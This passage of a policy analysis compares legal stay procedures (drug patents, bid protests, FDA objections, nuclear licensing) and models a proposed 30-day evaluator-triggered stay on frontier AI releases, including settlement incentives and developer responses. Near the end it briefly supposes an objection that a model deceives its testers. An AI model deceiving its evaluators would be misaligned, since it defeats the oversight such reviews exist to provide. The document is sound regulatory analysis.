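| German permit objection | Someone whose rights are at stake | An admissible objection | Yes, with exceptions | Until the dispute ends, or a few months after a court loss | The authority or a court | The permit holder | Varies by project |
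| Drug patent stay | The brand-name company | A listed patent and a lawsuit | Yes | Usually up to 30 months | The judge, in narrow circumstances | The generic maker and drug buyers | Generic makers won 29 of 40 decided disputes |
| Colour additive objection | Anyone adversely affected | A specific objection | Yes | Until the FDA rules | The FDA, by ruling | The manufacturer | 106 days for soy leghemoglobin; approved |
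| Other food additive objection | Anyone adversely affected | Enough to persuade the FDA | No | Until the FDA ends it | The FDA | The manufacturer | 67 months for aspartame; approved |
| Petition against a generic | Anyone | That public health requires delay | No | No fixed limit | The FDA | The generic maker and drug buyers | No delayed approvals in 2023 |
| Bid protest | A bidder | A valid allegation | Yes | Normally up to 100 days | The agency, with reasons | The agency and the winner | 41 days on average for defence protests; about half of protesters get some relief |
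| Nuclear operating licence | Anyone whose interest is affected | A supported contention | Yes | Until the board rules | Almost nobody | The owner and its customers | 44 months at Seabrook, partly due to hearings; licensed |

Most of the delays in the last column come from well-known disputes and are probably longer than usual. The average for bid protests is more reliable because it covers thousands of protests.

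The bid-protest and drug-patent stays both have firm deadlines, but only the bid-protest stay requires a decision by then. The 30-month stay in a patent dispute can expire without one. Where there was no deadline, the stay lasted until the agency resolved the matter, which took more than five years for aspartame. The Fable 5 order was short-lived, but it had no end date either. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department "reserves the right to reevaluate" its decision to lift the controls.

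Congress has tightened the rules on drug patent stays, petitions against generics and bid protests after companies used them to gain time, but each time it kept the basic procedure. Congress acted slowly. It limited repeated drug stays 19 years after creating the stay, and about five years after companies began using repeated stays regularly. An AI law would need such limits from the start, because a developer could lose its lead on several models before Congress acted.

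Requiring challengers to support an objection before it triggers a stay would have stopped some of the weak objections that delayed food colourings for months. It can also block good challenges when the challenger cannot see the evidence.

Few of these disputes ended with a permanent ban. In several, the company or agency made changes and went ahead, so a stay is most useful when someone can fix the problem before the stay ends.

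### Where AI differs

An American developer needs no permit that a challenger could suspend, so a law would have to apply the stay to the release itself. The definition of "deploy" in Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026) would be a good starting point. It covers making a frontier model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which would include hosted access and published weights.

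In China, by contrast, evaluation before deployment is an established part of AI regulation under 2023 rules on generative AI, according to Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*. A Chinese law could suspend that process when an outsider objected, though nothing suggests that China plans to pass one.

The developer also holds most of the evidence. Ziosi and colleagues note that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. So even a challenger with early access may have no official claim to contradict, unlike someone challenging a reactor application. Since April 2026, developers have given some of their most powerful models only to approved partners. Anthropic's programme for its Mythos model had roughly 50 partners, according to R&D World (2026). They could be well-informed challengers, but they depend on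 the developer for access.

Some developers have begun to give outsiders more access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's and reports that Anthropic has started working with some. An embedded evaluator could find a problem weeks before a launch. A stay law would have to specify whether the evaluator could use confidential information in a filing, perhaps under a protective order like those in bid protests.

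### How quickly models are replaced

From January to early June 2026, the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases was 49 days, down from about 170 in 2023. R&D World attributes these figures to "one tracker" without naming it, so readers can't check the method.

Release dates published by the research organisation Epoch AI suggest that 49 days is plausible but somewhat short. From GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI's main releases came 56, 28 and 49 days apart, or 84 and 49 days apart without the programming model GPT-5.3 Codex. Anthropic's Opus models, from 4.5 to 4.8, came 73, 70 and 42 days apart.

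Epoch AI also measures how long each model stays at the top of its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The 17 models that led after it, through June 2026, stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days. The tracker's 49-day figure matches this only by coincidence, because it measures how soon a company released another model of its own, not how soon any company overtook the leader.

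A 30-day stay would use up about three-fifths of a seven-week lead if competitors kept to their schedules. A 100-day stay, the limit for bid protests, would last about twice as long as the lead.

These comparisons probably overstate how fast a model loses its commercial value. Epoch AI counts even a slightly higher score as a change of leader. Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. The investor Tunguz used a different index and looked only at larger improvements at the frontier. He found a median gap of about three and a half months, though his data begin only in November 2025. Customers also keep paying for good models after a rival has overtaken them.

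The speed of AI development makes a stay expensive and also limits what it can achieve. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. A stay on a hosted model may therefore keep an ability from the public for only a few months before someone publishes a model that has it. Epoch AI's estimate is based on an index of general ability, so the gap in a particular dangerous skill could be much longer or shorter. A few months can still be valuable if software companies use them to fix the flaws the model can find.

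A short stay is easier to justify for published weights, which the developer cannot recall.

### Published proposals

No published proposal appears to let an outsider's filing stop a frontier release automatically, but several contain parts of such a system. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed "release gate regulation", in which regulators would decide whether to authorise a potentially dangerous model based on independent tests. If the results were not good enough, they could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. He expected the burden to be low because only a few companies could train frontier models, and only once or twice a year. Developers now release models much more often, so regulators would probably face many more decisions than he assumed.

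A House bill has a firmer timetable. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day review that the government could extend by another 30 days. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This protects developers from a delay like the one over aspartame, but it could let a dangerous model through if the agency is understaffed.

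Anthropic has changed its position on who should decide whether to block a model. In June it wanted the government to have authority to block or delay dangerous deployments (Quartz, 2026). The draft bill it circulated in October would have a judge decide. Amodei's latest principles would let the authorities block a release, a training run or internal use under clear procedures (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve its successors. That rule would cover internal work, which is outside the scope of a stay on release.

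In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill that would have required permits for the most advanced AI systems. *RTFB* (thezvi, 2024) reviews the text. A stay could have suspended such a permit. The House kill switch bill offers a way to make a halt less drastic. Rep. Lieu's office describes powers to reduce a model's capabilities or limit access to it before shutting it down completely.

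### An illustrative stay

The proposals and older systems suggest a stay with four main rules:

1. An accredited evaluator may file a documented finding about an unreleased model, including the steps needed to repeat the test.
2. The developer must then wait up to 30 days before releasing the model.
3. A technical panel screens the finding within five days, and the stay ends if the panel rejects it.
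4. An official may override the stay for reasons of urgency or public interest, but must give written reasons that a court can review.

In five days, the panel could check whether the evaluator had documented the finding properly, whether the test could be repeated, and whether the result, if confirmed, would indicate a serious danger. It could not establish in that time whether the model was safe. The NRC's boards ask similar questions when they decide whether to admit a contention. A test of whether a model helps beginners make a pathogen might take months to repeat, so the panel would sometimes have to judge a test's method without repeating it.

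Suppose the laboratory in the opening example were accredited and filed its finding a week before launch. The panel repeats the test and accepts the finding on day 5. The developer improves its filters and launches on day 30 instead of day 7, a delay of 23 days. If the panel had rejected the finding on day 5, the launch would have gone ahead on time. A weak finding filed just before launch would have delayed it by five days. Evaluators therefore need access early enough to file well before launch.

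Amazon could not have used this stay directly, because it was not a neutral evaluator and Fable 5 was already on sale. But if it had discovered the bypass before the launch, it could have passed its findings to an accredited evaluator. This would make use of a rival's expertise without giving the rival control over the delay. If Anthropic's account of the findings was right, the panel might well have rejected them within five days.

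Developers would need protection against repeated filings. Otherwise, an evaluator could file a second finding on day 29 and start another 30-day stay, much as GlaxoSmithKline did with its patents on Paxil. The simplest limit is one automatic stay per model. Anyone with a later finding would have to persuade an official or a judge to extend the delay.

The law would also have to say what happens if the danger remains on day 30. As set out above, the stay would end and the developer could launch. The stay therefore works best alongside a power like the Secretary's in the FRONTIER Act, so that an official can study the evidence during the 30 days and order a longer halt if necessary.

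The official could abuse the override by favouring some developers over others. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a related criticism of Amodei's proposals in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He objected that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI without addressing how to control the officials who could shut it down. Requiring written reasons and allowing court review would help, though a court might not rule until the 30 days were over.

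The first five days of the stay would also invite a constitutional challenge based on *Carter Coal*, because they would depend on a private evaluator alone. Starting the stay only after a government panel accepted the evaluator's finding would reduce that risk, but a developer could publish the weights in the meantime. Lawmakers could limit the automatic five days to releases that would publish the weights.

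If judges treated the release as speech, even 30 days might be too long without a court's involvement. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship law partly because it did not guarantee a prompt ruling by a judge.

| | Accredited evaluator with screening | Open to anyone, without screening | Judge's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay from a weak filing | Up to 5 days | Up to 30 days | Usually none |
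| Delay from a strong filing | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | As long as the order lasts |
| Main advantage | Ends weak challenges quickly | Anyone who finds a flaw can act | Someone independent rules before the developer loses anything |
| Main risk | Evaluators miss a flaw or hesitate to report it | Almost every major release waits | The judge refuses or acts too late |

A stay that anyone could trigger would help an unaccredited researcher who had found something serious. But frontier releases attract far more opposition than food colourings do, and one objector is enough to start the stay. Nearly every major release would probably face a filing, so the stay would in effect become a fixed 30-day waiting period. If lawmakers want that, they should legislate for it openly and have the government use the time to test the model.

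A judge would cause fewer unnecessary delays. The law could give challengers a clear right to ask for an order and set an easier test than *Winter*'s, perhaps based on a credible risk of very serious harm. This option might work best if the same technical panel advised the judge, although the hearing would take up some of the time saved.

### When a delay is worth its cost

A stay is worth its cost when the chance that it averts a harm, multiplied by the size of that harm, exceeds the cost of the delay. If *p* is the chance, *H* the harm and *C* the cost, the condition is

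*p* × *H* > *C*

The break-even chance is *C* divided by *H*. Suppose the harm would be $1 billion, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for property damage. If a 30-day delay costs society $60 million, or $2 million a day, the stay needs a 6% chance of averting the harm. If the delay costs $300 million, or $10 million a day, the stay needs a 30% chance. These costs are examples, and nobody appears to have measured the actual cost.

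The 6% in this formula is the chance that the stay prevents the harm, which is easily confused with the higher chance that the model is dangerous. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the evaluator is right, a 30% chance that the flaw would then lead to the harm, and a 40% chance that a month's delay would prevent it. Multiplying these gives 6%, so this fairly worrying finding would only just justify a delay costing $60 million.

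If nobody uses the 30 days to fix the model or protect its likely targets, the stay mostly postpones the harm, and the third probability may be close to zero.

Under this rule, screening could also prevent much of the delay from baseless filings. If ten launches each faced a last-minute filing, and nine of the filings were baseless, the panel would limit the delay to five days for each of those nine. The serious filing would still cause a 30-day delay. Without the panel, all ten launches would be delayed 30 days.

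| Cost of delay | Total cost with screening | Break-even chance | Total cost without screening | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million a day | $150 million | 15% | $600 million | 60% |
| $10 million a day | $750 million | 75% | $3 billion | Cannot break even |

The break-even chance here is the chance that the stay on the one serious model averts $1 billion of harm. The example assumes the panel makes no mistakes. If the panel sometimes rejected a serious finding, screening would save less than the table shows.

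The cost to society differs from the developer's lost revenue. Some customers would use another company's model during the delay, so part of the developer's loss would be a rival's gain. But many users get more value from a model than they pay for, and lost revenue does not include that extra value. For example, users who would have had a better medical or scientific tool lose a month of its benefits.

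The skills that make a model dangerous can also make it useful for defence. Mozilla used Anthropic's restricted Mythos model to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, according to R&D World, and the programme's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in total. Delaying such a model for everyone could leave software exposed for longer and cause some of the harm the stay was meant to prevent. A stay that covered only general release would avoid much of this harm, because trusted defenders could keep using the model.

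The rule gives less guidance about extreme harms. If the possible harm is $100 billion, a delay that costs $60 million is justified by a 0.06% chance of averting it. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.06% chance from one ten times smaller, so a challenger could justify almost any stay by describing a large enough disaster. But ignoring very small probabilities would be a mistake if the result could be millions of deaths. Requiring a documented finding is a reasonable compromise. The evaluator would have to show that the model could do something that might lead to a catastrophe, but not that a catastrophe was likely.

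A calculation for one release also leaves out the effect on competition between developers. Amodei described his own company's six-week delay in training its next model as "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. By his estimate, they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. One 30-day stay would use up only a small part of that lead, but a series of stays on American companies alone could use up much more. If less careful developers took the lead as a result, they could cause more harm than the stays had prevented.

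## How a stay would change what developers do

When delay is expensive, a developer facing a stay may remove a disputed feature or pay the challenger to withdraw, even if it expects to win. A simple model of the developer's choice shows when this would happen and which rules would make it less likely. Developers would also adapt before anyone objected, for example by testing earlier or giving evaluators less access, but there is much less evidence about this.

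### Fight, withdraw or settle

Suppose an evaluator objects to one feature of a new model, such as its ability to run code on its own, and the objection stops the whole release. The developer can contest the objection, but it must then wait for a decision and will lose the feature if the evaluator wins. It can withdraw the feature, which ends the stay at once. Or it can persuade the evaluator to drop the objection, perhaps by paying.

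If *d* is the developer's loss for each day of delay, *T* the length of the stay in days, *q* the chance of losing and *F* the value of the feature, then

cost of contesting = *d* × *T* + *q* × *F*

cost of withdrawing = *F*

The developer would pay no more than the lower of the two amounts to settle. The table uses illustrative numbers: a 30-day stay, a feature worth $75 million and a 5% chance that the developer loses.

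| | Loss of $10 million a day | Loss of $2 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the delay | $300 million | $60 million |
| Expected cost of losing the feature | $3.75 million | $3.75 million |
| Total cost of contesting | $303.75 million | $63.75 million |
| Cost of withdrawing the feature | $75 million | $75 million |
| Cheaper of the two | Withdraw | Contest |
| Most the developer would pay to settle | $75 million | $63.75 million |

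A developer might face the lower daily loss if its older model stays on sale and keeps most of its customers. That developer would contest, though it would still prefer a cheap settlement. With these numbers, contesting is cheaper than withdrawing when the daily loss is below about $2.4 million.

A high daily loss also makes the developer's response poor evidence of who is right. At $2 million a day, the developer contests objections that have less than a 20% chance of succeeding and gives in to stronger ones. At $10 million a day, the delay alone costs four times as much as the feature, so the developer gives in to even the weakest objection. This may partly explain why Anthropic built a new classifier for Fable 5 without conceding that the bypass was serious, and why agencies take corrective action in some bid protests they could win.

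The model leaves out legal fees, which are small next to these sums. It also leaves out the developer's reputation, although a developer that expects many challenges might fight one that would be cheaper to settle in order to discourage the rest. Finally, it leaves out the harm a dangerous feature could do, which gives the developer a reason to fix the feature even if delay costs nothing.

This adapts a model of lawsuits from *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985). In one of the paper's examples, a plaintiff pays $25 to file a $1,000 claim that has a 1% chance of success. A trial would cost the plaintiff another $100 for an expected return of $10, so the plaintiff would never go to trial. But the defendant has to spend $200 on a defence or lose automatically, so it will pay up to $200 to settle.

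In a dispute over a stay, the cost of delay replaces the $200. The challenger is in a stronger position than that plaintiff because an automatic stay continues without the challenger doing or spending anything more.

### Hold-up value

If the objection did not delay anything, the developer in the example would pay at most $3.75 million to settle it, which is the expected loss from a 5% chance of losing $75 million. Anything the developer would pay above that is hold-up value, which comes to $71.25 million when the daily loss is $10 million and $60 million when it is $2 million. In both cases, about 95% of what the developer would be willing to pay is unrelated to the merit of the objection.

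A challenger would usually get less than the full amount. If the two sides were equally good at bargaining, they might split the gain from settling. A challenger that had nothing to lose and gained nothing from the delay itself would then get about $37.5 million at the higher daily loss, even though its objection is probably wrong.

*Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking* (Lemley and Shapiro, 2007) shows that patent owners can use the same kind of leverage. The owner of a patent on one small part of a product can threaten to get a court to block sales of the whole product. Suppose a patented feature adds $1 to the value of a device on which the manufacturer earns $10, the patent has a 40% chance of being upheld in court, and the two sides have equal bargaining skill. Without this leverage, the royalty would be 20 cents per device. But if an injunction would make the manufacturer lose a tenth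 of its sales while it redesigned the device, and the redesign would cost a fifth of what the feature is worth, the paper's formula gives a royalty of 42 cents.

Lemley and Shapiro found that the overcharge is especially large for weak patents on minor features of profitable products. A frontier model with one disputed feature is much like such a product. Apple, Intel, Microsoft and other technology companies funded the research. Sidak's *Holdup, Royalty Stacking, and the Presumption of Injunctive Relief for Patent Infringement* disputes its account of hold-up.

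GAO's *Better Disclosure and Accountability of Settlements Needed* (1990) looked for "Fedmail" payments to companies that protested federal computer purchases. Companies filed 123 protests in six months of 1988, and the parties settled 51. Only two of the settlements involved money, for a total of $24,873. In most of the other settlements whose terms were known, the agency agreed to change something about the purchase, such as an overly restrictive specification. GAO also asked officials about earlier cases and identified nine paid settlements since 1985, worth about $1.5 million. A single dispute over a Census Bureau purchase accounted for $1.1 million of that.

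This suggests that cash payments were rare, but GAO warned that its figures were inconclusive because the parties had kept some settlements private. Agencies had agreed to correct something in every settlement they voluntarily disclosed, but not in some of the undisclosed ones. The pressure to pay was also much weaker than it would be for an AI developer, because suspensions averaged about 24 working days and an agency does not lose sales while it waits for new computers. Payments were common in drug patent disputes, where companies had far more at stake, although the brand-name companies were paying for more delay.

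### Making weak challenges less profitable

The next table applies different rules to the developer that loses $10 million a day.

| Rule | Cost of contesting | What the developer would do | Most it would pay to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | $303.75 million | Withdraw the feature or pay | $75 million |
| Bond covering the full loss | $18.75 million | Contest | $18.75 million |
| $10 million bond | $294.25 million | Withdraw the feature or pay | $75 million |
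| Loser pays legal fees | About $300 million | Withdraw the feature or pay | $75 million |
| Five-day screen | $53.75 million | Wait for the panel | $53.75 million |
| Seven-day stay | $73.75 million | Contest, but only just | $73.75 million |
| Public settlements | $303.75 million | Withdraw the feature or pay openly | $75 million |
| Ban on paying challengers | $303.75 million | Withdraw the feature | Nothing |
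| Right to launch without the feature | $10.9 million | Launch without it and contest | $10.9 million |

If a challenger must post a bond that covers the developer's whole loss, the developer can contest the challenge cheaply, because it gets its $300 million back if it wins. But hardly any evaluator could risk that much, so the rule would also stop most good challenges, while a rich rival could still afford to file.

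A smaller bond barely reduces the developer's costs, but it can change what the challenger does. A challenger with a 5% chance of winning would expect to lose $9.5 million of a $10 million bond if it saw the case through. If it only wanted money and could get the bond back by withdrawing early, it would withdraw once the developer refused to pay. To refuse, the developer would have to be confident that the challenger was bluffing.

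Fee-shifting, which makes the loser pay the winner's legal costs, eliminates nuisance suits in Rosenberg and Shavell's 1985 model. It also encourages strong cases. In another of their examples, a plaintiff has a 70% chance of winning $300 but would have to spend $250 on the case. The expected award is only $210, so the plaintiff would not go to trial. If the loser had to pay both sides' costs, including the defendant's $200, the plaintiff could expect a net gain of $75.

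Legal fees are a minor part of the problem for an AI developer, so making the loser pay them would do little. Making the challenger pay for the delay as well would have the same drawbacks as a full bond. Bid protests provide no evidence on this, because Congress repealed its loser-pays pilot for large defence contractors before it took effect. The Federalist Society's *Independent Review of Procurements Is Worth It* had criticised the plan as unwarranted.

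An early screen reduces what a challenger can demand to drop a weak objection. *Solving the Nuisance-Value Settlement Problem* (Kozel and Rosenberg, 2004) defines a nuisance claim as one that a litigant can profitably offer to settle for less than it would cost the other side to have it dismissed. The paper proposes mandatory summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on whether a claim is strong enough to continue.

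The table assumes that a panel accepts the weak objection 5% of the time and that the developer then gives up the feature. The developer would wait for the panel's decision instead of giving in immediately. But five days of delay would still cost it $50 million, so a challenger could demand a large sum to withdraw the objection on the first day. If the stay started only after the panel accepted the objection, the challenger would lose that leverage, but the developer could launch before the panel ruled.

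At this daily loss, contesting becomes cheaper than withdrawing the feature only if the stay is shorter than about seven days, so the developer would still withdraw it if the stay lasted ten days. With a three-day stay, the most the developer would pay falls to $33.75 million.

Public settlements let officials and other evaluators see whether the flaw was fixed, though they do not change the developer's costs. GAO recommended disclosing all settlement terms for bid protests. It did not want to require approval, because that would slow settlements. One drawback of disclosure is that other challengers learn which developers pay.

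Since December 2018, federal judges have had to approve payments made to people for dropping appeals against class action settlements. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of a large group. A member of the group who objects to the settlement can appeal, which can hold up everyone's money, and the group's lawyers sometimes pay the objector to drop the appeal. Fitzpatrick (2020), in *Objector Blackmail Update*, found six requests for approval by April 2020. Judges granted four, including one for $1.9 million to twelve objectors in a case over faulty airbags. In two of the four, the judges noted that paying the objector would avoid further delay from the appeal.

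Fitzpatrick also found that appeals in settled class actions rose from 107 in 2018 to 120 in 2019, even though the number of settlements fell. This is weak evidence that the rule failed, because the count includes appeals by people other than objectors. The payments may also have become less lucrative, since the known amounts closely tracked the time the objectors' lawyers had spent. In *What Is a Fair Price for Objector Blackmail*, Cabraser and Steinman are more positive about the rule and write that judges have already used it to stop improper objections.

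Fitzpatrick would prefer a complete ban on paying objectors to withdraw. He argues that a ban would deter only people who object for money, while bonds and penalties also deter people who want a better settlement. His argument applies well to AI, because an evaluator who wants a flaw fixed does not need a payment from the developer.

Rosenberg and Shavell (2004), in *A Solution to the Problem of Nuisance Suits*, proposed a milder version, in which a defendant could ask a court not to enforce any settlement. A plaintiff unwilling to go to trial would then have no reason to sue. Sichelman, in *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits*, replied that this would also stop people with good cases from suing, such as the plaintiff with the 70% chance, who under the ordinary American rule on costs can get something only by settling.

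A ban on paying challengers to withdraw their objections would be hard to enforce. After state courts became hostile to weak lawsuits over mergers, lawyers took similar claims to federal court and dropped them in return for extra disclosures and a fee, avoiding further scrutiny by judges. An AI developer could similarly make a trivial change to its model and give the challenger a consulting contract or free computing power. But the ban should not stop bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws, not for withdrawing objections.

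Even a perfectly enforced ban would leave the developer with the same choice between contesting the challenge and withdrawing the feature. If a stay cost $10 million a day, the developer would still give up a feature that is probably safe.

The last rule in the table addresses this by letting the developer launch on time without the disputed feature and add it later if the developer wins. If the feature earns its $75 million evenly over 300 days, leaving it out for 30 days costs $7.5 million. The 5% chance of losing the remaining $67.5 million adds about $3.4 million. The FDA's stay on the salmon colouring astaxanthin was similarly narrow. In patent cases, Lemley and Shapiro found that hold-up shrinks if courts regularly give companies time to redesign a product before an injunction takes effect. The rule works only for features that the developer can switch off, so it would not help if the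 objection were that the model deceives its testers.

### Challengers who do not want money

A rival may gain from the delay itself. Suppose a 30-day stay would shift $50 million of profit from the developer to a rival. The rival would file even if it expected to lose, and would want at least $50 million to withdraw. If the developer would pay up to $75 million to avoid the stay, they could still settle. If the rival stood to gain $100 million, the developer's $75 million would not be enough.

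The rival would also have a reason to challenge the whole model rather than one feature, because the developer could end a dispute over a feature by removing it. A ban on payments would not stop a rival that wanted delay. The ban would also need to cover trades, such as two developers agreeing to drop their objections to each other's models.

Leading developers release new models so often that one that challenged a rival's release would have to worry about retaliation against its own. This might discourage weak filings, but it could also lead to a truce in which companies keep quiet about one another's serious flaws. This is conjecture, and the older cases provide little evidence about it.

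Campaigners often want a change to the product, and they can use a delay to get it. In the early 1970s, environmental and fishing groups opposed the Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan, which released warm cooling water into Lake Michigan. *A Peoples History of Palisades Atomic Reactor* (2024), by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, quotes a local newspaper's account that the plant's opponents held up the licensing hearings while they fought for cooling towers. The owner agreed to build the towers.

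According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Final Environmental Statement Related to Operation of Palisades Nuclear Generating Plant* (1972), the towers would add about $67 million in construction and operating costs and reduce the plant's output by about 3%. The commission's staff thought the warm water did too little harm to justify the expense, and warned that the towers would release chemicals into the lake. If the staff were right, the groups had used the delay to get an expensive change of little value. But the original design would not have met the Environmental Protection Agency's recommendations for the lake after 1973, so the owner might have had to change it anyway.

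Some nonprofits say they are more reliable than challengers who want money. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2017), a think tank that has itself objected to class-action settlements, told federal rule-makers that only nonprofits could consistently see good objections through. It had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because a group that refuses payment has no reason to drop a good objection for a private deal.

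A group that opposes all new frontier models would not accept money or a safer version of the model, so the developer would have to contest the objection or wait. An evidence screen would be the best protection against weak filings from such a group, because the panel can judge the finding without judging the group's motives.

### Before anyone objects

The evidence best supports the prediction that developers would arrange outside testing earlier. If an evaluator files its finding 30 days before the model is ready, the developer loses no sales to the stay, and contesting costs only $3.75 million in the example. Drug patent stays likewise did less harm than they might have because they ran alongside the FDA's review. During the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to some models, though perhaps not only because of the suspension.

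Early warning alone is less useful. Lemley and Shapiro found that knowing about a doubtful patent before designing a product often does little to lower the royalty a company pays. The company can avoid the patent by leaving out the feature, but that means giving up the feature over a patent that may be invalid. A developer that hears about a weak objection six months before launch has the same problem unless someone can rule on the objection in time.

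In the model, developers have little reason to launch more slowly as a precaution. Holding back a finished AI system for 30 days would cost $300 million in the example, while giving in to a challenge would cost $75 million. A developer would slow down only if it still had useful work to do or thought the danger was real. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases, and that OpenAI had paused some work over safety concerns. Neither company faced a stay, so the report is evidence that safety concerns can slow a launch, but not that the threat of a stay would.

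A developer might instead launch a more restricted product. In the month before Fable 5's release, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on its cybersecurity safeguards. It also blocked a wider range of probably harmless requests than in any earlier launch. This was a little like withdrawing part of a feature in advance, though Anthropic said it did this to make the rest of the model widely available. The government still imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch the model off for everyone, so a developer could not assume that extra caution would prevent a challenge.

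Staged release is already common. According to Axios, both OpenAI and Anthropic release some models to selected partners first. If a stay covered only general release, a paid preview would keep some revenue coming in, which might reduce the daily loss enough for the developer to fight a weak objection. The Palisades plant similarly operated at 20% of full power from November 1971 and 60% from March 1972, before it had its full-power licence. The idea that a stay would encourage more staged release is an inference from the model.

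Developers might split updates to avoid a stay, though this is conjecture. If a stay applied only to models much more capable than their predecessors, a developer could release several small upgrades that each fell below the threshold. This would have some benefit, because smaller changes are easier to test and reverse. Lawmakers could prevent abuse by applying the threshold to all changes since the last full review combined.

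Stays would give developers a strong incentive to limit evaluators' access, though there is no direct evidence that they would do so. If an evaluator with early access had a 10% chance of filing an objection that cost the developer $75 million, granting access would cost the developer $7.5 million on average. A developer that could refuse access might do so, especially if only people with access could trigger a stay. But secrecy can also provoke challenges. Defence contractors told RAND that evasive debriefings had led them to file protests. The simplest solution would be to require a minimum level of access.

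Developers might also respond to a stay by using a model internally for longer. This too is conjecture, although unnamed sources have described developers considering it for other reasons. A model that helps a company's own engineers build its successor is valuable even when customers cannot use it, so a stay on release would hurt the developer less. Longer internal use could also mean that outsiders know least about the most capable models. But developers need revenue to pay for computing power, so they would be unlikely to keep a profitable model to themselves for long.

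Meta and Google both delayed AI products in Europe while offering them in other places, which is some evidence that developers facing a stay would launch elsewhere first. Those companies were dealing with regional regulators, whereas an American stay could cover an American developer's releases worldwide. If the stay covered only releases in the United States, a developer could offer a hosted model abroad while contesting the objection at home. Publishing the weights abroad would defeat such a stay completely, since Americans could download them the same day.
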